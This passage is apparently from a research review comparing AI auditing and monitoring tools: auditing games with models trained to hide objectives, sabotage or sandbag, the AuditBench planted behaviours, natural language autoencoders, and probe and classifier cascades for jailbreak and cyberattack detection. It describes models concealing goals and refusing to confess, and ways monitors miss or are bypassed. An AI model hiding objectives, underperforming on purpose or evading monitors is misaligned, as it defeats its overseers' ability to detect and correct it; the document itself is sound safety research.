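They tried this on medical models with a planted bias about patients' age, sex or race. At $q = 0.8$, one of these models gave the biased answer as often as before and came closer to the original model in other respects. When an AI auditor investigated 163 such models, all three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, its success correlated closely with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Whoever trains the test model therefore affects how well both the baseline and the white-box tools perform.

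One way around these problems is to use secrets that no researcher planted. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. They tuned each method on ten questions, tested it on 90 others and collected ten replies to each. A fact counted as recovered if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. Plain text continuation, examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects worked best, though none removed all the falsehoods. Asking the same model to judge the replies detected false ones nearly as well as using an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took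 less compute.

The choice of questions still matters on this test. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes falsely. They expected that a white-box method that removes the refusal direction from the model's weights would have won on questions the models always refuse.

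## Auditing games with human teams and AI investigators

The secret-keeping tests gave an auditor one exchange with the model and the output of one tool. A real auditor chooses what to ask, follows up on odd replies and decides when to stop, so a tool can produce good evidence without changing the auditor's conclusion. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden trait into a model, then score the conclusions of investigators who try to find the trait without being told what it is. The fair measure of a tool is its uplift, which is how much more often the same investigators succeed with it than without it.

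### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known game comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (March 2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to favour whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even where users wouldn't want it. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe its two stages of training. The first stage included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from putting chocolate in recipes to not telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that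 it was doing so.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could use the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send text and read replies. The first three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, analysis of the training data and attacks on the model's behaviour. The fourth team didn't find it.

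The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is weaker evidence for white-box tools than it looks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explains that interpretability tools helped auditors in earlier experiments by leading them back to the training data that caused the behaviour. A team with the data but not the weights might therefore have won too.

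### Searching the training data by meaning

In Section 5.4 of the 2025 paper, semantic search was competitive with the SAE, even though it doesn't use the model's activations. Semantic search embeds the query and every passage of the training data, then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An auditor who has noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe could search for "AI models that add chocolate to please a grader" and find the invented study, even if no document uses those words.

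Later experiments suggest why the two methods are close. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI investigator that played the same game, and found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. They worry that an SAE may in effect be a complicated search interface for incriminating data. If so, an SAE trained on the model's data should count as access to that data, and its baseline should be a search of the same documents.

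The conditions here also favoured semantic search, because the documents described the objective almost outright. A real fault may come from many documents that each contain little evidence of it, or from a reward that no document describes. Search would be a weaker baseline in those cases, although the SAE might also do worse.

### How little four teams can prove

Suppose that access made no difference and that one of the four teams was going to fail anyway. The chance that it would be the one team with restricted access is

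$$\frac{1}{\binom{4}{1}} = \frac{1}{4}$$

so chance alone gives this split one time in four. With three teams on each side and a perfect split, the figure would be 1 in 20. The success rates are just as uncertain. Teams with a 37% chance of winning would still win three times out of three about 5% of the time, and one failure says very little about what other teams with the same restrictions would do.

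We also shouldn't expect a useful tool to produce a perfect split. If a tool raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, a very large effect, a trial would need about 23 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. A trial of that size is unlikely because it would require recruiting 46 teams of interpretability researchers for three days.

More teams wouldn't help if the groups also differed in other ways. The table lists the main ones.

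| What may differ between teams | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experts may choose the tool they know, and would have won without it | Assign toolkits at random |
| Hours | A team that keeps going finds more | Fix the hours, including time spent learning the tool |
| Access | Weights and training data often come together | Vary the two separately |
| Computing budget | One team can afford a thousand queries and another fifty | Set one budget for queries and tools together |
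| Knowledge that something is planted | A team that expects a secret keeps looking until it finds one | Tell every team the same, and include clean models |

In a repeat of the 2025 game, what each participant can access deserves the most care. The 2025 game had only two conditions, one with both the data and the white-box tools and one with neither, so it could not separate the value of interpretability from the value of the data. Doing that also requires a condition with the data alone and one with the white-box tools alone.

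### A fairer trial for analysts

Skill is the hardest of these differences to equalise, but a trial can remove most of its effect by having each analyst use every toolkit. The first audit of a model gives away the answer, so each analyst has to use each toolkit on a different model. The smallest balanced version has two toolkits and two models. Toolkit A is chat and semantic search, toolkit B adds an SAE, and the models are called W and X.

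| Analyst | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model W, toolkit A | Model X, toolkit B |
| 2 | Model W, toolkit B | Model X, toolkit A |
| 3 | Model X, toolkit A | Model W, toolkit B |
| 4 | Model X, toolkit B | Model W, toolkit A |

Analysts use each toolkit on each model equally often, and each toolkit comes first equally often, so neither an easy model nor practice favours one toolkit. A real trial would repeat the pattern with more analysts and models, and assign analysts to rows at random. Habits from the first audit can still carry over to the second. An analyst who learns to ask about training data while using an SAE may keep asking about it in the second audit without one, which would make the SAE look less useful than it was.

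The gain in precision can be large. Suppose each audit gets a score out of 100, which varies with the analyst's skill (variance $\sigma_s^2$) and with everything else (variance $\sigma_e^2$). The difference between two audits then has variance

$$2(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2) \ \text{ for two different analysts}, \qquad 2\sigma_e^2 \ \text{ for the same analyst}$$

With standard deviations of 20 for skill and 15 for the rest, these come to 1,250 and 450, so a trial with separate groups would need almost three times as many audits for the same precision.

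If the outcome is only success or failure, the evidence comes from analysts who succeed with one toolkit and fail with the other. Suppose 24 analysts take part, and 12 of them either find both traits or miss both. Of the other 12, 10 succeed only with the SAE and 2 only without it. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Hiding the toolkit from graders is harder in auditing games than with one-word guesses, because graders can identify it from a report that cites "latent 4,112". One solution is to grade the stated conclusion first, with the evidence removed, and then grade the evidence separately.

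The trial also needs models without hidden objectives, because an auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model will find every planted one. A success rate therefore means little without a false alarm rate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one experienced auditor five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. The auditor worked from about 2,100 conversations produced by an automated tester and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Someone guessing at random would do this one time in 32, or one time in 10 if they knew there were three saboteurs.

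Their game also shows that a good tool's summary can hide evidence the tool has collected. The automated tester's report clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage in the other two, but the averages hid it because even the benign models misbehaved in many small ways. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, so the game tests the easy case.

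*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators tried to detect models that hide their abilities in tests. Fine-tuning on a correct demonstration detected these models better than the other methods the investigators tried, but false alarms limited its usefulness here too, because it sometimes improved benign models and made them look suspicious.

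### Replacing people with AI investigators

A language model can replay the same game hundreds of times without remembering the answer, which no person can do. Anthropic cites this and the difficulty of recruiting enough experts as main reasons for building its AI investigator. The investigator solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and used an outer loop to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

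Some of that rise comes from making more attempts. At 13% per attempt, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 43% of the time. So if a group of investigators uses a tool, the baseline needs a group of the same size.

Uplift for an AI investigator also may not carry over to people. Anthropic's investigator sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, and its developers tested it on the same game they had used to improve it. But if AI investigators do most audits in the future, their uplift is what matters.

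### AuditBench

Auditing a single target model, however many times, can't show whether a tool works on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or synthetic documents about it. They then taught the model not to confess, either by training on replies that gave nothing away or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises replies that confess. These combinations produced four models per behaviour. According to their summary, before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts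 and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the figures were about 2% and 1%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and it got at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, with 16 runs on each target. The table gives some of the results.

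| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, choosing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a second model setting up many conversations | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answers for it, with a second model writing many openings | 51.6% |
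| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped only on the easiest targets, those trained on documents and without KTO, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best of the tools, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any kind of target.

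The success of plain-text continuation also depends on how the targets learned their behaviour. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which are themselves plain text. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

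These averages are less precise than 896 runs per set-up would suggest, because the 16 runs on one target tend to succeed or fail together. The standard error at 35.5% would be 1.6 percentage points if runs were independent, but 6.4 points if all 16 runs on a target always had the same outcome, since there would then be only 56 independent results. Comparisons are more precise than this because the set-ups share the same targets, but 14 behaviours are still a small sample of what might go wrong in a model. A new benchmark would gain more from extra behaviours than from extra runs.

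The set-ups in this comparison also have unequal query budgets. The limit of 25,000 tokens covers what the investigator writes but not what its tools return. One call to a tool that uses a second model can send 100 prompts to the target, while an investigator that wrote 100 prompts of 60 tokens itself would use about a quarter of its limit. None of the 13 set-ups has a second model write 100 ordinary chat questions. That baseline would show how much of the gain comes from unusual prompting and how much from asking more questions. Wang and colleagues limit a related imbalance in their own auditing test by counting each white-box reading the investigator requests as two turns.

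The white-box tools may also have been at a disadvantage, because the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle all returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, and the investigator couldn't choose other text. A model that behaves oddly only with Anthropic employees may have nothing unusual in its activations until somebody mentions Anthropic. An investigator might learn more from these tools if it could first provoke a strange reply and then read the activations behind it.

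AuditBench doesn't include clean models, and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses among the investigator's ten. An investigator might list flattery and self-promotion for any chatbot, so a natural chance baseline is an investigator that names ten behaviours without talking to the target.

### Why a tool that works alone may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and asked a language model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

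Investigators underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway. The same methods scored much higher when a second model wrote the prompts, because this removed the problem.

Tools can also distract the investigator. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator wasted effort following these leads. Investigators that read the summaries from Petri questioned the target only about a third as often as those with no tool. They found the target's excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries, but they identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 runs, compared with 17 without them. A tool that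 lowers average performance can therefore still be useful if the auditor uses it in only some runs.

The third difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target wrote programs that passed tests by listing the expected answers. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the truth, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Black-box tools have the same problem. Petri's summaries described another target becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

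SAEs helped most clearly with a target that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this scepticism in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance led it to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 targets including this one, so even eight successes may overstate how well the SAE works.

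### Describing activations in words

Part of the tool-to-agent gap comes from output that is hard to read. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, returns ordinary sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

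$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

NLAs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, as SAEs are, but with text in place of the latents. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies of the model on summaries of what the model has just read. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions also contain made-up details, so the researchers advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens.

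For the auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Haiku model with the planted objective. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know the 2025 paper. It could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search of the training data or a combination. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at the same layer, on generic text without the synthetic documents. A report succeeded only if it established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so listing odd habits wasn't enough.

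| Training data the investigator could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins with an NLA, under 3% without |
| First-stage data only, including the synthetic documents | Search alone did well, and the NLA added nothing |
| Data from all stages | The NLA raised the win rate |

The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Investigators with all the data did worse than those with data from only the first stage, because they assumed the fault lay in the later training and searched mainly there. So an NLA was most useful where the baseline was unavailable or badly used. That is still valuable, since an auditor of a real model may have no data or not know which data to search.

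An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 13% success rate and a 3% one requires about 115 runs in each condition. That many runs is routine with AI investigators but impossible with human teams.

The set-up favours the NLA, however, because the researchers put both tools at a layer where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might have chosen the wrong layer. To match a real audit, researchers would have to train NLAs at several layers and divide the investigator's time among them.

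The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the synthetic documents. Some of its descriptions may come from this knowledge instead of the activation it is given. One could check this by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku model and counting how often it still mentions reward-model bias. A matching baseline would fine-tune a copy of the target on harmless summaries, without activations, and question that copy. The source hardly matters to an auditor as long as the answer is right, but the method that needs fewer resources would be better.

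The third is the grading rule, which the researchers adapted from Anthropic's earlier work. They added a clause to credit evidence from inside the model, because the old rule had undervalued it. They hand-graded 22 reports to check the grader and froze the grader before scoring all the runs. The new clause seems a reasonable correction, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA supplies, so the results under the old rule would be worth reporting as well.

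Cost is a smaller obstacle. The main training stage for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 1,150 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. Using the NLA takes a lot of compute, because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation it describes. An investigator could get a long reply from the target with the compute needed for one description.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

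Every target so far had a trait that researchers put there, usually by narrow training that leaves unusual traces. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues measured uplift on behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum, whose inputs are named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it said that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the original names had caused it.

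An AI agent found thousands of such cases in real conversations with chatbots and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting new replies. Each test became a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had only this text, while the others could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

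| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly worsened Gemini's predictions. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Insufficient tuning is an unlikely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and of tokens read, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings, while the baseline needed no such tuning. They had also filtered out claims whose causes seemed too vague or whose edits changed several things, but the tools did no better on the unfiltered set.

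The predictors did use the tools' output. Access to a tool changed 8% to 16% of their answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, and these changes roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Weaker clues were common, but the predictor could already read most of them in the conversation, and adding them to its estimate raised AUROC by 0.001.

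This suggests why the same tools do better on planted traits. When a model with a secret word represents "gold" in a conversation that never mentions gold, the word stands out, and an investigator only has to notice it. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, and the investigator has to tell which of many visible things was responsible. Success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

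Karvonen and colleagues discuss the test's limits. The predictor can't change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. Outside the test, anyone who can query the model should simply run the edits. A full investigation cost about two dollars, so it is the baseline to beat for explaining this kind of behaviour. Interpretability is most needed where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The null result is only indirect evidence about those cases, but a tool deserves less trust there if it can't identify causes even where people can check them.

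This test may also be unfair to NLAs, which are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than judge ones someone else has supplied. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour, such as an early Claude model answering English questions in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. There were only four cases, and the descriptions came from people who already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. But asking a language model for a list of guesses takes little effort, so anyone claiming that a tool generates hypotheses should include such a list as a baseline.

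## Comparisons made for deployed monitors

A monitor in a product has to judge every request as it arrives, whereas an auditor can spend days on one model. The baseline for a new monitor is whatever already does that job. For Anthropic, that was the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen Claude's conversations for jailbreaks. That version added 23.7% to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Its replacement adds about 1% to compute costs. A detector that scored better on a benchmark would not have been worth adopting if it had cost more to run than the first version or refused more harmless queries.

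### Misses, delay and upkeep

AUROC is a poor metric for a product because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and only the lowest are acceptable in a product. A detector could catch nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 0.1%, catch everything beyond that point, and still have an AUROC of 0.999. With a million harmless requests a day, its operators would have to accept 1,000 daily false alarms to catch any attacks. A more useful comparison fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and counts the attacks each detector misses at that rate.

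Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study at Anthropic, found that results at a single false-alarm rate were too noisy, so they averaged over a range on a logarithmic scale. If $T(x)$ is the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of $x$, their score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{T(x)}{x}\,dx$$

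False-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. A detector that catches 40% of attacks in the first range and 80% in the second scores 0.60, whereas an ordinary average across all rates from 0.1% to 10% would give 0.76.

The delay a monitor adds depends on where it gets its input. A probe adds almost no delay because it reads activations that the model has already computed. A small separate classifier can read the prompt while the main model does, but if it checks the reply, the user has to wait for at least one more pass, through the classifier.

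The separate classifier is easier to maintain than the probe. When a developer replaces the model, somebody has to retrain the probe and choose its threshold again, but a classifier that reads only text can stay as it is until the attacks change.

### A cheap probe in front of a costly classifier

Many teams combine a probe and a language-model classifier in a cascade. The probe handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the classifier. Suppose that a product gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that the probe costs \$0.00001 per request and the classifier costs \$0.001.

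| Probe's decision | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 40 | 949,560 |
| Pass to the classifier | 760 | 49,240 |
| Block | 200 | 200 |

If $N$ is the number of requests, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the probe and the classifier, and $f$ is the share passed on, the total cost is

$$N(c_1 + f c_2) = 1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.001) = 60 \text{ dollars}$$

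Running the classifier on everything would cost \$1,000. Only 5% of users wait for it in the cascade.

Suppose the classifier catches 700 of the 760 harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones. The cascade then misses 100 attacks and raises 1,200 false alarms. The classifier alone might also miss 100 but raise 3,000 false alarms, because it would see harmless requests that the probe allows in the cascade. If having a person check each alarm costs $5, the cascade saves $9,000 on false alarms and only $940 on compute, so a comparison that counts only compute can leave out most of the savings.

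### Reusing what the model has already computed

Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors that use little compute with a strong baseline, a set of separate classifiers fine-tuned on the same data. Both had to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, and the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks and real attacks by people who had tried to break other classifiers. The four smaller baseline models needed between 0.6% and 25% of the compute of the largest model, which was the one being guarded.

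A linear probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest of these models. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. The researchers improved the probe without retraining it. They scored each token separately, kept a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and used the highest value of that average as the prompt's score. For token scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the plain average is 0.4, while the running average peaks at 0.75. With this change, the probe's performance fell between that of the models that used 2% and 9% of the compute.

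Retraining just the last layer of the large model worked even better, performing about as well as the separate classifier with 25% of the compute. The compute figures for these methods (0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer) are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The ranking by compute is reliable, but outsiders can't check the ratios.

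With either method as the first stage, a cascade cost less than a tenth as much to run as the largest model alone, with no significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were even slightly more accurate than the largest model, probably because the two stages made different mistakes. But nobody had attacked these detectors directly. An attacker who learns to make the first stage classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence can bypass the second stage. The baselines could also improve with more training data, as small models usually do.

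*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covers the broader task of detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm. It compares probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B with prompted and fine-tuned language models. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the compute. The earlier operation counts for Gemma-2-9B give a similar ratio. This saving depends on the product already running the 70-billion-parameter model. Running that model just for the probe would take far more compute than running the smaller classifier. McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probes with the more compute-intensive monitors to improve detection.

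### Gemini's probes and million-token prompts

Long inputs were a much harder test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble legitimate security work. The baselines were existing kinds of probe and three Gemini models prompted with a description of the task. The long test prompts placed a request among whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

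The table gives error rates in percent. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
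| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4 | 0.2 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Windowed attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, peak of running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

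The attention probe was a strong baseline on the short texts of Kantamneni and colleagues, but it missed most attacks here. The harmful token in the earlier three-token example got a weight of 0.91, but it would get only about 0.00002 among 900,000 tokens if the rest scored like the harmless ones in that example. Taking the highest running average, as Cunningham and colleagues did, can instead cause false alarms, because a very long prompt gives harmless text many chances to produce one high value.

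Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe, a compromise between error and training cost, for further tests. The probe, trained only on short prompts, computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

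In Kramár and colleagues' results, two language models, Flash and Pro, have lower overall errors than every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. Flash also missed half as many disguised attacks as the windowed probe. The probes' advantage is that they cost over 10,000 times less.

The researchers tuned the probes more than the language models. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, but used only nine prompts for the language models. This probably mattered little, because choosing the best starting point typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the best probe design and the averaged linear probe differed by almost 4 points. The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they answered yes or no, so nobody could adjust a threshold to avoid false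 alarms. A fine-tuned classifier like Anthropic's would have been a useful additional baseline.

The cascade gave the best results. When Flash decided the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the error was lower than with either method alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These gains are uncertain because the error bars mostly overlap and the researchers chose the best points on the curve using test results. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the researchers warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

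### Goodfire and Rakuten's detector of personal data

SAE probes have done well in at least one product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agent. To protect privacy, the team trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, which varied more in format and length. The team mainly measured recall because missing personal data was the most serious error.

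The SAE probes had higher recall than dense probes (classifiers on the raw activations) and lost less recall between synthetic and real data. They also beat attention probes. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probes when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when it only had to cover half of it.

The comparison seems fair to the dense probes. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both kinds of input and kept the best for each. It also tuned the attention probes extensively. It does not describe comparable tuning for the fine-tuned DeBERTa model, so it may have put less effort into that model than into the probes, and more tuning could have widened DeBERTa's lead.

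Goodfire also compared its probe with prompted language models. At similar accuracy, the probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, although Goodfire's marketing page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose activations the probe reads, gave an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the probe. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so fine-tuning Llama on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

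A probe on a product's own model adds almost no compute, but this one requires running a separate Llama model alongside Rakuten's agent just to supply activations. The separate model does let Rakuten replace its main model without retraining the detector. Goodfire's best argument against DeBERTa is that another probe on the same Llama model would add almost no compute, while another fine-tuned detector may need its own model. This argument favours dense probes as much as SAE probes, and dense probes don't require training an SAE.

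Goodfire's result doesn't overturn the negative results from the 113 datasets. Goodfire was surprised by it and suggests that the larger distribution shift, a smaller dictionary, labelling single tokens or the Japanese text may explain it. On English-only data, the SAE probes did not beat the dense ones. The SAE had trained on a large amount of unlabelled Japanese, which Llama supports poorly, and this may explain much of the advantage. A team with similar data has good reason to try an SAE probe if it also tries a fine-tuned small model.

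Goodfire sells interpretability tools and ran this comparison with its customer. It also developed and tested the probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect models that cheat to earn a reward. A vendor's involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but a customer for whom SAE probes failed would be much less likely to appear in a published case study. Readers can't estimate a success rate from one success without knowing how many companies tried SAE probes.

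Such results are hard to check because the data is private, and nobody outside the companies can rerun the test on Rakuten's messages or Google's user traffic. The published scores also come from collected test sets. A stronger trial would assign live requests to two monitors at random and then have people label a sample of what each allowed. In the cascade example, only about one in 10,000 allowed requests is a missed attack, so reviewers would need to label roughly 100,000 to find ten. But random assignment would ensure that both monitors faced the same mix of users and attacks, which a comparison of error rates before and after a launch can't do.

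### Monitors that put activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, but tools that translate activations into text can reveal things nobody specified in advance. Natural language autoencoders, one such tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, were used in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey argued in December 2026 that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Evaluation may be the hardest of these three. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

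The natural baseline for a monitor that reads activations is a language model that reads the monitored model's output and written reasoning. This baseline may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations could therefore do worse than the baseline on one model and better on its successor without having improved, so developers need to repeat the comparison with each new model.
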